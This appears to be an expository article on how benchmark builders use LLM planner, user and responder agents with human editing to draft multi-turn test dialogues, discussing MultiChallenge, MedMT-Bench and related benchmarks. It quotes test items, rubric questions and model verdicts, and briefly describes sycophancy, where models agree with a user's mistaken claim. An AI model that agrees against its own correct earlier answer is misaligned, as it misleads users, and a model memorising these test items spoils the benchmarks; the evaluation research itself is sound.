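# Building Adversarial Multi-Turn Test Dialogues with LLM Agents and Human Review

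## What a constructed test dialogue is and how it is made

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to take the whole conversation into account when they answer a message. A model can handle single questions well but still ignore a condition that the user set six messages earlier. Researchers measure such lapses with test dialogues, which are conversations that stop right after a user's message so that the model under test has to write the next reply. Good test dialogues take people hours to write, so some benchmark builders have several LLM agents (models that each play one role under written instructions) draft them, and then have people check and rewrite the drafts.

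Two benchmark papers describe this method in the most detail. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) describes 273 general-purpose test dialogues built at Scale AI, a company that supplies training and evaluation data. *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes 400 medical test dialogues built at ByteDance using broadly the same method.

### The parts of a test dialogue

A test dialogue consists mainly of its history, which is all the user and assistant turns before the scored answer. The history ends with the final user turn, which makes the request that the tested model must meet. Each dialogue also has an instance-level rubric, a set of one or more pass-or-fail questions that apply only to that dialogue. A person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores responses) reads the reply and answers those questions. In MultiChallenge, a history has at most ten turns,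 and the average dialogue has five turns and about 1,230 words. MedMT-Bench dialogues are much longer, with 22 rounds on average and 52 at most. They also include a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that sets the assistant's role, workflow and limits.

In one MultiChallenge item, for example, a user in a hurry asks where to take a girlfriend to dinner. Over the next messages the user leans towards an Italian restaurant in Chicago with a garden patio. In the fourth message, after a question about reservations, the user adds, "Btw she has a nut allergy". The assistant immediately recommends telling the restaurant when booking. The next three exchanges cover which table to ask for, how to make the evening special, and where to find desserts on a seasonal menu. In the eighth message the user asks for a surprise that the girlfriend has not tried before, along with its ingredients,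 but does not mention nuts.

The allergy is the anchor of this dialogue, meaning the earlier instruction or detail that the correct final answer depends on. The final turn doesn't mention the allergy, so the model must work out that it matters. If the user had asked whether the girlfriend has any allergies, the model could have answered by finding one sentence. The request for ingredients makes scoring easier, because someone who has never seen the conversation can check the reply for nuts.

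Sirdeshmukh and colleagues print the replies of six models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a gelato with goat cheese, cashews and caramel, Llama 3.1 405B a tart with an almond filling, and Mistral Large a peanut butter ice cream bar. OpenAI's o1-preview kept to desserts that are typically free of nuts and warned about the allergy throughout. The verdicts on the other two models are hard to accept as printed. Gemini 1.5 Pro gets a pass although its galette has pistachio paste in the filling. GPT-4o also gets a pass, but the written explanation below it describes the same reply as a failure because of a pecan pie, which does not appear in the printed reply.

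The paper also has a shorter version of the item, in which the user asks for dessert recipes to make at home. Its rubric question is "does any of the dessert recipes suggested in this response contain any nuts?" MultiChallenge's general rule is that "yes" means a pass, but the safe answer to this question is "no", so the scorer needs to know which answer counts as a pass.

### Four ordinary ways to fail

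The dialogues are "adversarial" in the sense that the people and agents who write them look for a model's mistakes and keep the conversations in which mistakes occur. These are everyday mistakes, such as forgetting an instruction. In security work the word often refers to defeating safeguards, which is a separate subject. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues gave their planning agent fairly strict instructions. The conversation has to be one that a real user could have, the agent may not "gaslight" the model into an error, and a reply that misses only a minor part does not count as a failure.

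Within those limits the team distinguishes four types of failure.

Instruction retention (69 dialogues) tests whether a model keeps following a rule that the user sets in the first turn for the whole conversation. No later user turn contradicts the rule. In the printed example, a festival organiser rules out films with UK age ratings of 15 or 18, then in the third message asks for historical films that show diverse cultures. Both Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large recommended *Gladiator*, which has a 15 rating. Llama's reply included a note that gave the film a 12 rating, so at least for that title the model may have retained the rule but got the rating wrong. A pass-or-fail verdict does not distinguish that error from a failure to retain the rule.

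The nut allergy example belongs to the inference memory type (113 dialogues). In these dialogues, a detail from an earlier user turn bears on the final request, and the model has to recall the detail and make the connection unprompted. The builders avoid final turns that ask for the detail directly.

In reliable versioned editing (41 dialogues), the user and model revise a document through several versions, and the final turn refers back to one of them. In one example, a user planning a workshop receives six versions of a schedule, then asks to return to the one from before the ending time changed and add a 60-minute sponsor talk, without dropping or shortening any session or starting early. The right version is the third, which has a one-hour lunch. Five of the six models produced a schedule with a 90-minute lunch. The sixth, o1-preview, used the right version and passed, although it left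 out the half-hour of registration and coffee at the start of the day. The failure criterion was only whether the model had found the right version, judged by the length of the lunch.

Self-coherence (50 dialogues) tests whether a reply agrees with what the assistant said earlier, even when the user suggests otherwise. Giving in to whatever the user says is called sycophancy. In the example, the assistant gives a novice seven steps for setting up an e-reader, with registration as the fifth and downloading a book as the sixth. Several messages later, the user says the device is charged, switched on and connected to Wi-Fi, and asks whether choosing a book is all that remains. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and o1-preview agreed that it was.

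For medicine, Yang and colleagues derived five types of test dialogue from failures in real applications, and the overlap is considerable. The largest group (152 of 400) tests memory over a long conversation. For example, after discussing several patients, the user asks "How should he be treated?" and the model must identify who "he" is. Another 98 call for a clarifying question, as when a patient first reports having diarrhoea seven or eight times and finally says three or four times a day. The remaining dialogues test whether a model keeps to its instructions after noisy or non-compliant earlier turns (41), whether it corrects itself and stays within its limits when a user pushes (63), and whether it deals with several requests buried in one message (46).

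### Why agents draft and people correct

Researchers wanted harder dialogues because older tests were no longer useful for distinguishing between strong models. In *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that an assistant can answer each question correctly and still fail the user overall because its replies are confusing or inconsistent. MT-Bench, a widely used test from 2023, covers multi-turn exchanges in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. But according to Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all had near-perfect scores on it by the time the newer MultiChallenge benchmark came out. No model reached 50% on MultiChallenge at publication, and by February 2026 the best score on Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* leaderboard was about 66%.

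An established way to get hard test items is to have people write them against a model and see which ones it gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers received a short passage and a target label, then wrote a statement whose relation to the passage (it follows, it contradicts, neither) a model would misjudge. Two other people checked each success, and a third broke ties. The model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed errors on 9.52%, or about half of the apparent failures. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to whole conversations. Crowdworkers held 14-turn chats with bots and tried to draw out offensive replies, and three other annotators verified the labels. The team held out 191 of the 5,784 dialogues in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data as a fixed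 test set. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the approach into an open platform and stated its aim, which still applies, as finding examples that the model gets wrong but another person would not. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022) used language models to write the items and kept people as checkers.

Much of the reason for that last step is to save money and effort. Writing against a model gets harder as models improve. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, a confirmed error took about 200 seconds on average; in the second and third rounds, which used stronger models, it took 355 and 284 seconds. Those items were only short statements. For a complete test dialogue, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues measured 154.4 minutes of human work from scratch and 73.6 minutes from an agent-written draft. Over 273 dialogues,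 the difference would come to nearly 370 hours. They report only the two averages, without the spread or whether the same people did both kinds of work, but the choice of annotators alone probably does not explain a gap of that size. Yang and colleagues also cite time and labour as their reason for using agents, but give no figures.

Having one model write both sides of the conversation in a single pass would take even less work. The usual objection is that such conversations come out too easy or unnatural. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues did not measure this, so for their benchmark the objection rests on the argument that a model writing both sides never sees a real reply and so cannot tell whether the trap works. In MultiChallenge, the planning agent revises its strategy as real replies come in, and the system discards any conversation that reaches its turn limit without a failure.

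Builders also revise the agents' drafts. The finished MultiChallenge dialogues differ from their drafts by 25.5% on a string-similarity measure. The result from Adversarial NLI suggests why this revision is needed. When a model and a writer disagree, the writer is sometimes wrong, and an LLM that writes to make another model fail can make the same mistake.

### Fixed histories and live simulated users

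Instead of storing a conversation, builders can also have an agent play the user anew for each model they test. This *live simulation* is common when the skill being tested includes asking good questions. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a medical dataset with 2,082 test cases in eight disease categories, in which an LLM patient works from a hidden profile. The patient reveals symptoms turn by turn as the doctor model asks questions, so two doctor models can have quite different conversations about the same illness.

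With a fixed history, every tested model receives the same words and writes one reply. The replies are therefore directly comparable, and a person can check the conversation once, before anyone uses it. However, the tested model has to continue from assistant turns it did not write, which affects what conclusions the score can support. A fixed history may have begun as a live conversation. In MultiChallenge, the drafting agents talk to a real model, and the conversation becomes fixed only when people take it over for editing. Similarly, Xu's crowdworkers chatted with live bots, and their conversations became a static test set.

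### From draft to finished item

The steps below are in logical order, but in real projects they overlap. For example, MultiChallenge annotators judge the models' failures during their review, and the MedMT-Bench team generated scoring points together with the final questions. Some drafts are discarded along the way. A stage's yield is the share of drafts entering it that are accepted.

1. Generation: a planner designs the conversation in a written strategy, the blueprint, while a user agent writes the user's turns from it and a responder plays the assistant.
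2. Automatic checks: LLM judges or simpler programs screen the drafts before people spend time on them.
3. Selection by model failure: a failure filter keeps a dialogue only if a set number of models in a chosen group, the panel, answer it wrongly (in MultiChallenge, at least three of six).
4. Expert editing: trained annotators, or medical graduates in the case of MedMT-Bench, correct errors, rework unnatural turns and discard what they cannot repair.
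5. Independent second review: people who did not edit the dialogue assess it, and where two or more different reviewers assess the same one, the procedure is a cross-review.
6. Adjudication: a further reviewer decides the cases on which earlier reviewers disagree.
7. Writing the scoring question: the builders settle the instance-level rubric, which in MultiChallenge a human rater writes as the final step in producing the item.

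## How planner, user and responder agents produce a failing dialogue

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues produced the drafts for MultiChallenge with MMSE, a multi-stage, multi-agent system for generating evaluation examples. Its planner influences the responder only through the user agent.

### What the planner starts from

For each conversation, MMSE takes in a topic seed, a persona and a configuration for one of the four failure types.

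The topic seed comes from a two-level list, and its content depends on the failure type. The 39 seeds for inference memory are details for the user to mention in passing, such as a dietary restriction, a budget or a wish to stay within walking distance. The 12 seeds for instruction retention are rules for the assistant, such as answering only yes or no, or replying in haiku. For versioned editing, the seeds are kinds of document (a CV, a budget, a speech). For self-coherence, they are mostly kinds of statement the assistant might later contradict, such as an enrolment limit of 700 seats.

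The persona is a short description of a user, which MMSE samples from PersonaHub, a large collection of such descriptions on Hugging Face. Personas add variety, so that a nurse and a retired engineer don't ask about the same dinner in the same way. The planner's printed prompt template has no slot for a persona, but the sample blueprint opens with one, a travel blogger who loves food, so the persona is presumably supplied with the topic.

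The configuration has five parts: the failure type's name, its definition, pass criteria, failure criteria and some sample failures. For inference memory, a reply passes if the model recalls the necessary context and uses it in the reply. It fails if the model shows "any indication" of having forgotten or misremembered a key detail. The planner needs these criteria because the same behaviour can be right in one type of dialogue and wrong in another. For example, in one instruction retention seed, the user tells the assistant to agree with everything, but an assistant must not agree with everything in a self-coherence dialogue.

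The sample failure for inference memory is a dinner date with a girlfriend who can't eat nuts. One of the topic seeds uses the example "my girlfriend has a nut allergy", and the restaurant dialogue that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues print has the same premise. This is only one case, but it suggests that examples in the inputs can influence the drafts quite strongly, which works against the variety the personas are supposed to supply.

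The configuration for versioned editing defines the task as combining several evolving instructions, and its sample failure is a holiday itinerary that leaves out a requested change. Neither the definition nor the example includes going back to an earlier version, although the printed test item depends on it. A planner could therefore follow the configuration and still produce a draft that the editors have to rework.

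### The loop

With the inputs in place, MMSE runs as follows.

```
 1  take a topic seed, a persona and a category configuration
 2  pick one responder at random from six models
 3  planner: write the first blueprint
 4  repeat:
 5      user agent: read the blueprint, write the next user turn
 6      responder: read the conversation so far, write a reply
 7      planner: read the conversation, check for a failure
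 8      if there is a failure: save the conversation for editing; stop
 9      if the turn limit has been reached: discard the conversation; stop
10      otherwise: planner: revise the blueprint
```

In line 3, the planner must specify how the user will introduce a single challenge, how to work it into a natural conversation, and when the failure should appear. It must not draft the messages themselves. In line 10, it outputs the whole blueprint again, separating completed turns from those still to come.

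The user agent's output in line 5 has three parts: a note on its approach, the message, and a stop flag. Its messages must be "context-free", meaning that the responder has to work out from earlier turns what the user is talking about. For example, the user agent can write "Can you adjust that reminder?" but not "Can you adjust the reminder for 10 November about the restaurant in Marseille?", which would identify the reminder without the earlier turns.

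The planner cannot end a conversation directly. It writes a stop instruction into the blueprint, along with the failing reply, why it counts as a failure and why it isn't the result of "gaslighting". The user agent then sets its stop flag. The rules in the user agent's prompt allow a stop only after a failure, but one of the prompt's two sample outputs sets the flag with the note "The model passed all checks." The program therefore can't use the flag alone to decide whether to save or discard a conversation, and would also have to check the planner's reasons.

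"Turn" has two meanings here. In the sample blueprint, every message is a turn, so the ten-turn plan contains five user messages and five replies. Finished items are also limited to ten turns, but the finished restaurant dialogue has eight user messages, so in that limit a turn must be a user message plus its reply.

### An invented conversation, step by step

Suppose MMSE has picked inference memory, the seed about personal relationships, and the persona of a bus driver who likes to cook. The limit is ten messages. The table paraphrases what each agent writes.

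| Exchange | Planner's current blueprint | User agent's message | Responder's reply | Planner's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mention a sister's nut allergy in passing, talk about her party, then ask for a dessert | Should he hold his sister's birthday dinner at home or in a restaurant, given her nut allergy? | At home, where he controls the ingredients | No failure; the reply took the allergy into account |
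| 2 | Leave food alone for a while | How can he seat twelve people in a small flat? | Two tables end to end and some borrowed chairs | No failure; the request had nothing to do with the allergy |
| 3 | Try an ordinary request for food | What main course can he cook the day before? | A vegetable lasagne, which the reply describes as free of nuts | No failure; the model still applies the allergy |
| 4 | Change approach: find a theme whose traditional desserts often contain nuts, and introduce it through another subject | She loved her holiday in Sicily; what music would suit the evening? | A list of Italian songs | No failure; this turn only prepares the next |
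| 5 | Ask for a dessert on that theme, with ingredients | What dessert would remind her of Sicily, and what goes into it? | A ricotta cake with pistachios and ground almonds | Failure; stop and save |

The planner works from the blueprint and the conversation. The user agent has both, along with its own earlier notes. The responder has only the user's messages and its own earlier replies, and nothing in them marks the allergy as the anchor.

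In the finished test dialogue, the history would end with the question about Sicily, and the ricotta cake would drop out.

The verdict would have been different if the responder had given the same recipe in its last reply but told the user to leave out the pistachios and almonds for his sister, because this would have shown that it remembered her allergy. The planner's instructions are to give the model the benefit of the doubt in such cases and continue testing. Because this conversation has reached its limit, MMSE would discard it instead.

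### Why the plan changes during the conversation

The third exchange shows why a fixed plan is risky. The original blueprint depended on a gap between the first mention of the allergy and the request for dessert. The responder shortened that gap by describing the lasagne as free of nuts, which brought the allergy up again. The planner couldn't have predicted this. The same thing happens in the printed restaurant dialogue, where the assistant repeats the allergy as soon as the user mentions it.

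The responder may also disrupt the plan by asking a question that the user agent has to answer, or by misunderstanding the request and taking the conversation elsewhere. Under its instructions, the user agent treats the blueprint as a guide, so it can adjust its wording to the latest reply even before the planner has revised the strategy.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compares static test cases, including dialogues from MultiChallenge, with methods that interact with the target model while searching for a failure. MMSE combines the two approaches by adapting a dialogue to one responder during drafting and then keeping the finished dialogue as a static test case.

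Adaptation also makes the conversation a little less ordinary with each addition, although some users do talk in such complicated ways. If a model does well, the planner has to make the test more complex, and asking a different question may not be enough. The sample blueprint shows how quickly this can escalate. In the first version, the travel blogger mourns a closed restaurant in Marseille, asks for a reminder to write a blog post about it, talks about another restaurant, and then asks to change the reminder. The model's first reply expressed sympathy appropriately, and the planner took this as a reason to raise the difficulty even though the exchange had tested nothing. The second version adds a visit to a market, a cooking class, a second reminder for the same date, and a request to merge the two reminders.

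Sirdeshmukh and colleagues do not report a comparison with fixed blueprints. Adaptation seems likely to find more failures, since the planner can use the replies to revise its blueprint. It is unknown how many more it would find, or how much less realistic the dialogues would become.

### Why the responder varies, and what the discards take with them

For each conversation, MMSE randomly picks a responder from six models, the same six whose replies to the restaurant item appear in the paper. If it always used the same responder, the planner would keep adapting to that model's habits, and the whole benchmark might end up covering only that model's weaknesses. Random choice spreads the adaptation across six models, but each dialogue is still tailored to one of them, so the builders test every draft on all six and require at least three to fail.

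The six responders are chosen evenly, but their shares of the saved drafts are uneven because only conversations with a reported failure are kept. If each model gets the same number of conversations, its share of the saved drafts is its failure rate divided by the sum of all six rates. Suppose five responders fail in 30% of their conversations and the sixth in 10%. The sixth takes part in about 17% of all conversations but supplies only 0.10 / (5 × 0.30 + 0.10), or about 6%, of the saved drafts. The strongest responder therefore has the least influence on the benchmark, although its failures are probably the most informative about where good models still go wrong. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues do not say how many of the finished dialogues came from each responder.

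MMSE also loses some good test dialogues because it discards conversations based on o1-preview's responses alone. The other five models might have failed on a conversation that o1-preview handled well, but they are never tested on it. Testing the last user turn on the other models before discarding the conversation would recover some of these dialogues. The extra model calls would probably cost far less than the human time spent on each finished item.

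The most serious omission is that the paper doesn't report how many conversations were discarded, so the yield of the generation stage is unknown. The published benchmark would fit a planner that finds a failure in every second conversation because the models are unreliable in ordinary use. It would fit equally well if the planner finds one in every fiftieth, and the 273 finished dialogues record rare lapses that took a determined search to uncover. A count would show how hard the planner had to look, but not how often real users meet such failures, since the planner deliberately seeks them out.

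### The same agent seeks the failure and declares it

The planner has to bring about a failure and also judge fairly whether one has occurred, and these two jobs conflict. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a later adaptation of the method to speech, includes pseudocode in which a single call to the planner returns both the revised blueprint and the verdict on the latest reply.

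Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tried to limit false reports of failure by instructing the planner to be "VERY lenient". The planner must consider whether the model read the request and understood the intent behind it. If the answer is "even remotely yes", the response does not count as a failure. Requiring written reasons for each failure should also help, if only because it gives the editors something to check.

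However, these instructions conflict with the other material the planner receives. The configuration for inference memory counts "any indication" of forgetting as a failure, and the one for instruction retention counts any departure from the initial rule. A reply that gets nine details right and misses the tenth fails under the inference memory configuration but passes under the prompt. The sample blueprint follows the stricter standard and lists a reply as a failure if it omits any activity or place the user has mentioned.

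One of the sample failures is doubtful. In the self-coherence configuration, the assistant first gives the distance from the Earth to the Moon as about 384,400 kilometres. The user later asks how far light travels from the Earth to the Moon in one second, and the assistant's answer of 300,000 kilometres counts as a contradiction. But light does travel about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so the assistant may have answered correctly, depending on how it worded the reply. A planner that learns from this sample could easily report a contradiction between two figures that measure different things.

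The Marseille blueprint could lead to a false failure in another way. Its revised version requires the reminder to fall exactly three weeks after the day of the conversation and counts a wrong date as a failure. A responder that doesn't know today's date can't work out the right one. It may also be unable to set reminders at all, and the honest reply would be to say so, but the printed parts of the plan don't allow for that answer. The planner could record either limitation as a lapse of memory.

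Even with better instructions, the judgement is hard for a language model. To notice that a reply ignored something from six messages earlier, the planner has to keep track of the same details that the responder lost. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had LLM judges score replies from the full conversation and the category criteria, the judges agreed with human raters just over a third of the time. The planner has an advantage over those judges because it chose the anchor and so has a specific failure to look for, but it also has a disadvantage because its task throughout the conversation has been to produce the result it now has to assess.

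Repeated checking adds to the problem. The planner checks every reply, and the conversation ends the first time it reports a failure. Let *r* be the probability that a reply contains a real failure, and *f* the probability that the planner wrongly reports a failure in a sound reply. If the planner catches every real failure and both probabilities stay the same throughout the conversation, the share of false failures among the saved drafts is

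(1 − *r*)*f* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

If *r* were 5% and *f* were 3% (invented figures), about 36% of the saved drafts would be false failures, even though the planner misjudges only three sound replies in a hundred. If a stronger responder lowered *r* to 1% and *f* stayed the same, the share would rise to about 75%. The turn limit doesn't affect these proportions. As responders improve, editors will therefore spend more of their time on conversations in which nothing went wrong, unless the planner's judgement improves too.

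The planner can also make the opposite error and miss a real failure. Suppose that in the third exchange of the invented conversation, the responder had suggested pasta with walnut sauce and the planner had missed it. The conversation would have continued, and if a later reply then failed and MMSE saved the draft, every tested model would be given a history in which the assistant had already treated the allergy as unimportant. A lenient planner makes this more likely because it waits for an unmistakable failure and lets borderline ones into the history.

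Sirdeshmukh and colleagues do not report how many of the saved drafts contained false failures. They tell annotators to check whether the models failed for a fair reason and give examples of unfair failures, so such failures were evidently common enough to need the instruction.

### Turning the draft into a plan for people

MMSE saves the conversation, which people then edit. Gosai and colleagues, who also work at Scale AI, kept most of the loop for their benchmark of spoken conversations, but their system saves a strategy instead, which people use to hold a new conversation aloud.

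They first had to change the tests, because much of versioned editing, such as reworking code or the format of a text, makes little sense in speech. They replaced it with *voice editing*, in which speakers correct themselves as they go ("Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six"). They also added inference memory items in which the anchor is a sound. In one, the user mentions buying "one of these cool things" while something vibrates in the background, and several turns later asks how to use it. The model has to infer from the noise that the object is probably an electric toothbrush or razor.

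The automatic part then runs much as before. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, is the planner, and GPT-4o is the user agent. A speech synthesis model converts the user agent's text to audio for a responder that accepts speech, either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The responder answers in text, so the planner can check the reply without processing audio. If the planner finds no failure, it makes the next turn more complex. If the dialogue reaches the turn limit without a failure, the system returns nothing.

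When the planner finds a failure, it also works out the cause and describes it for a human reader in a paragraph of plain-English advice. In one example, a user mentions at the very beginning that they like making macramé plant hangers. The user then talks about meal planning and parenting, and brings up other crafts that their child enjoys. Later they ask for gift ideas, and the model fails if it suggests one of the child's crafts. The advice explains the trick, which is to introduce a competing set of hobbies that belongs to someone else, but it doesn't prescribe the messages.

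Some of these blueprints also include rules that keep the test fair. In one, the assistant plays devil's advocate for a poet, and the user may not add instructions that contradict the first set. In another, about a pretend stock trade, the user asks only for recaps and calculations based on figures the assistant supplied, "so any inconsistency is on the model, not you." The voice editing example mentions that the assistant may be unable to make phone calls and tells the contributor not to worry about it. A limitation of that kind could have produced a false failure in the Marseille example.

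Contributors receive the blueprint and a definition of the failure type, then talk to one of the same two audio models for three to eight turns. They have to put the plan into their own words, and they can add conditions or change the subject. After each turn they read the model's reply and check that the conversation is still coherent and that the model hasn't already failed in an unrelated way. They stop when they find a failure of the right type.

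This changes what happens to the planner's mistakes. In MMSE, a false failure ends up in a draft that somebody has to recognise as faulty. In the audio version, the contributor tries the planner's suggestion, finds that the model handles it correctly, and moves on to something else. But the contributor still both tries to make the model fail and decides when it has failed, so Gosai and colleagues have other people review the result.

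On average, 65% of attempted conversations used a blueprint. Gosai and colleagues present this as evidence that the blueprints are effective, but it mainly shows that contributors used them. Judging whether they helped would require comparing the share of attempts that ended in a confirmed failure with and without a blueprint. The paper doesn't report those figures, or how closely contributors followed the blueprints, which they were free to depart from.

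Better evidence for having people record the dialogues comes from Gosai and colleagues, who transcribed the recordings for 385 of their 452 conversations, turned the transcripts back into synthetic speech, and tested the models again. They left out items that depended on sounds or interruptions. All seven systems that they tested with text output did better on the synthetic version, with an average relative gain of 7.5%. Much of that average comes from GPT Realtime, which rose from 24.2% to 29.4%, while the other six gained between about 0.8 and 2.1 percentage points. Three systems that answered in speech did slightly worse. The effect is modest overall, but among the systems with text output it was largest for voice editing, which tests how systems handle hesitations and half-finished corrections. A transcript keeps the words of a correction but loses much of the hesitation in how a person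 says it.

The automatic loop could not have added the background noises either, because the only audio step in its pseudocode is text-to-speech conversion. For the 42 items that depend on a sound or a tone of voice, that anchor is in the human recording.

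## Other divisions of the work, and what each agent may see

MMSE's planner designs the conversation, revises the design and decides whether a reply has failed. Later benchmarks divide these jobs among several agents, and some also restrict what each agent can read.

### A test question written after the conversation

Yang and colleagues' MedMT-Bench uses five agents, none of which revises a strategy after each reply. A system agent first writes standing instructions for the two speakers, a user agent that plays a patient or clinician and a responder that plays the medical assistant. Once the conversation is complete, a generator writes a difficult final question aimed at one of the five failure types, along with the points that a correct answer must cover. A verifier tries the candidate questions on several models and selects the promising ones.

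The raw material is a pool of about 50,000 questions. The team took some from the user's side of existing medical text datasets and had an agent write others to go with medical images.

Unlike an MMSE conversation, a MedMT-Bench conversation can continue after a mistake, which makes it easier to reach an average of 22 rounds. The generator also has a long record in which to find an anchor, and the final question is less closely tailored to one responder's weaknesses.

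Some failure types still need preparation. To test whether a model keeps to its instructions after noisy turns, the builders deliberately give it a history containing replies that break the system prompt. To test safety limits, they choose a turn at which the user agent makes a request that conflicts with the system prompt, such as asking a strictly medical assistant for fun games.

Yang and colleagues build the dialogues in scenes that follow the order of medical care: health consultation before diagnosis (291 of the 400 test dialogues), advice to professionals on treatment (53), and rehabilitation and monitoring (56). For each later scene, the system extracts a portrait of the patient from the previous conversation and uses it to produce the new inputs. A patient can therefore keep the same illness and history from first complaint to recovery without anyone writing the whole story in advance.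 However, mistakes in the portrait can carry over. If it left out a drug allergy, the agents in the next scene might prescribe that drug, and if it recorded the wrong operation, every later turn would be based on that error. Yang and colleagues describe this step only briefly and do not report how accurate the portraits are.

Length seems to make the test harder. On four failure subtypes that depend on long context, the models' average scores fell as the number of rounds rose from 10 to 35. Longer dialogues may also differ in content, so length is probably not the only cause.

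When the same agent writes the question and the answer key, it can easily leave out a detail that everyone else needs, because it already knows the answer. In one of the printed dialogues, a patient with a spreading infection has surgery, mentions severe nausea after an earlier anaesthetic, and later has a suction dressing on the wound. The final message asks whether something "similar to after the first procedure" could come from the dressing, and the model is supposed to recognise the nausea. But the message as printed doesn't name a symptom, while the scoring point quotes a complaint about the stomach that isn't in it. Claude 4 Opus answered about pain and Gemini 2.5 Pro about back pain, and both failed. GPT-5 asked which symptom the patient meant, gave advice for several, and passed. If the models saw the message as printed, the two that failed had too little information to identify the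 symptom.

### Keeping information apart

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant notices needs that the user has implied but not stated. In one dialogue, a user who had finished preparing an art installation mentioned loading the car after work. GPT-5.5 passed by replying with a checklist of the equipment discussed earlier. Another model praised the plan and wished the user luck, which was marked as a fail.

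Before each conversation, an LLM writes a scenario with a hidden goal, an opening request and two or three anchors. In one scenario, a shop worker asks for a one-page summary of eight weeks of till and waste figures. The hidden goal is to prepare for a meeting with the store manager and ask for more responsibility. The anchors are that the manager has scheduled a 15-minute talk for next Wednesday, that the worker keeps weekly notes on problems solved, and that the records are very good. Another LLM call expands the scenario into a turn-by-turn blueprint of the conversation.

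The planner then runs the conversation by giving the user agent an instruction for each turn, with an intention and some content but no finished wording. It also marks three to six turns per dialogue as *triggers*, whose replies will be scored. For each trigger, the planner must write criteria for a pass, partial credit and a fail before the responder answers.

MMSE's planner, by contrast, can adjust its standard to whatever a reply lacks. In ProactBench the standard already exists, and a trigger stays in the benchmark even if the responder passes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played the assistant throughout, passed 23 of the 191 triggers that come after the user has finished the main task, and Harfi and colleagues kept those 23 too.

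The agents receive different information:

| Agent | What it receives | What the design withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Persona, scenario, blueprint, conversation so far | The prompt that sets the user's style |
| User agent | Persona, style prompt, the planner's order for the turn | The job of planning and scoring |
| Responder | Conversation so far | Persona, style, scenario, blueprint, triggers, criteria |
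| Judge | Conversation up to the trigger, criteria, the reply | Persona and style prompt |

Harfi and colleagues set these limits to address four threats to the validity of the scores. One is that a judge might reward a reply for matching the user's tone. The user agent writes in one of 24 styles, some terse (5 to 25 words per message) and some chatty (40 to 100 words), with variations such as blunt or emotional. The planner does not see the style prompt when it writes the criteria, and neither does the judge when it applies them.

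Two other threats concern the responder. If it saw the criteria, it could write its answer to fit them. If it knew the persona or scenario, its replies would contain knowledge no real assistant would have at that point. Every tested model would then read those replies as part of the history, so the contamination would affect all the scores.

The remaining threat is an "information dump". If the shop worker mentioned the meeting, the notes and the good records in one message, the model would only have to combine them. The planner may therefore disclose at most one primary anchor per user turn. This limit also lets the planner write criteria that depend only on what the user has disclosed so far.

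Harfi and colleagues admit that some information about style reaches the planner despite the rule against it. The planner doesn't see the style prompt, but the LLM that wrote the blueprint did, because a terse user reveals fewer details per message and the plan has to allow for that. They argue that style affects only the pace of the conversation and that the criteria depend on the disclosed anchors.

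The leak is probably larger than that. The blueprint's format includes a field of style instructions for the user agent, and the planner's prompt includes the blueprint. The planner also reads the conversation so far, so from the second turn onwards it can see whether the user is chatty or rude, as can the judge. Removing the style prompt removes the instruction to consider style, but the planner can still see the style. The dialogues could be used to test directly whether this affects the criteria, since the team prepared each of 25 scenarios in ten styles. If the criteria for the same scenario were equally strict in all ten, the leak would matter little.

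The limits also separate only prompts, not models, because GPT-5.4 serves as planner, user agent and judge. When Harfi and colleagues gave a sample of the same replies to judges from two other companies, GPT-5.5 still led on the triggers after task completion, but its lead over the next model fell from 25.5 points to 8.2 with one judge and 5.0 with the other. Some of the original gap may therefore come from the judge's bias toward replies from its own model family. The new judges still used criteria that GPT-5.4 had written, so the comparison can't show whether the criteria are also biased toward that family.

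### One agent for both speakers

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not use a separate agent for each speaker. Its benchmark, built at Alibaba's map service Amap, tests how human-like an assistant's replies are. Four agents produce the 500 test dialogues, each of which ends with a user's message.

A reference analyser extracts profiles of style and rhythm from 50 conversations selected by experts. A diversity agent tracks which of 18 scoring dimensions and which kinds of situation are underrepresented in the set. A case generator then writes the full conversation and its evaluation criteria. A critic compares the result with a checklist and can send it back for revision up to three times.

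The case generator works from a 14-field specification that covers the setting, the user, the shape of the conversation and the test plan. The team drew the settings and users from 1,767 real conversations with an AI assistant, which contained 12,799 user messages.

With one writer, a conversation is much less likely to stray from the test, but the writer also knows the test plan while it writes the assistant's turns, which Harfi and colleagues tried to prevent. It could have the assistant overlook an obvious question because the answer would spoil the final turn. The critic may catch an unnatural reply, but it can't supply what a real responder would have written. This may be acceptable for GrowLoop, because its builders score only the reply to the last message. It would be more serious in a self-coherence test, where the earlier assistant turns contain the anchor.

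The choice of the 50 reference conversations could also narrow the benchmark. Lin and colleagues selected conversations where three experts had agreed on the score for each of four model replies. This makes sense for the conversations' other use, training the scoring criteria. But when the experts later rated 712 replies to generated dialogues, they were unanimous on only 51.1%. The conversations that set the style are therefore ones where people find quality easy to judge, and they may be less subtle than ordinary ones.

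### How simulated speakers break down

Using a separate agent for each speaker doesn't guarantee that they respond to each other. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared real counselling conversations with synthetic ones, including 2,050 they generated. In some of these, separate agents played the patient and the counsellor, while in others one model wrote the whole conversation in a single pass. The team then labelled the patient's emotion in each turn.

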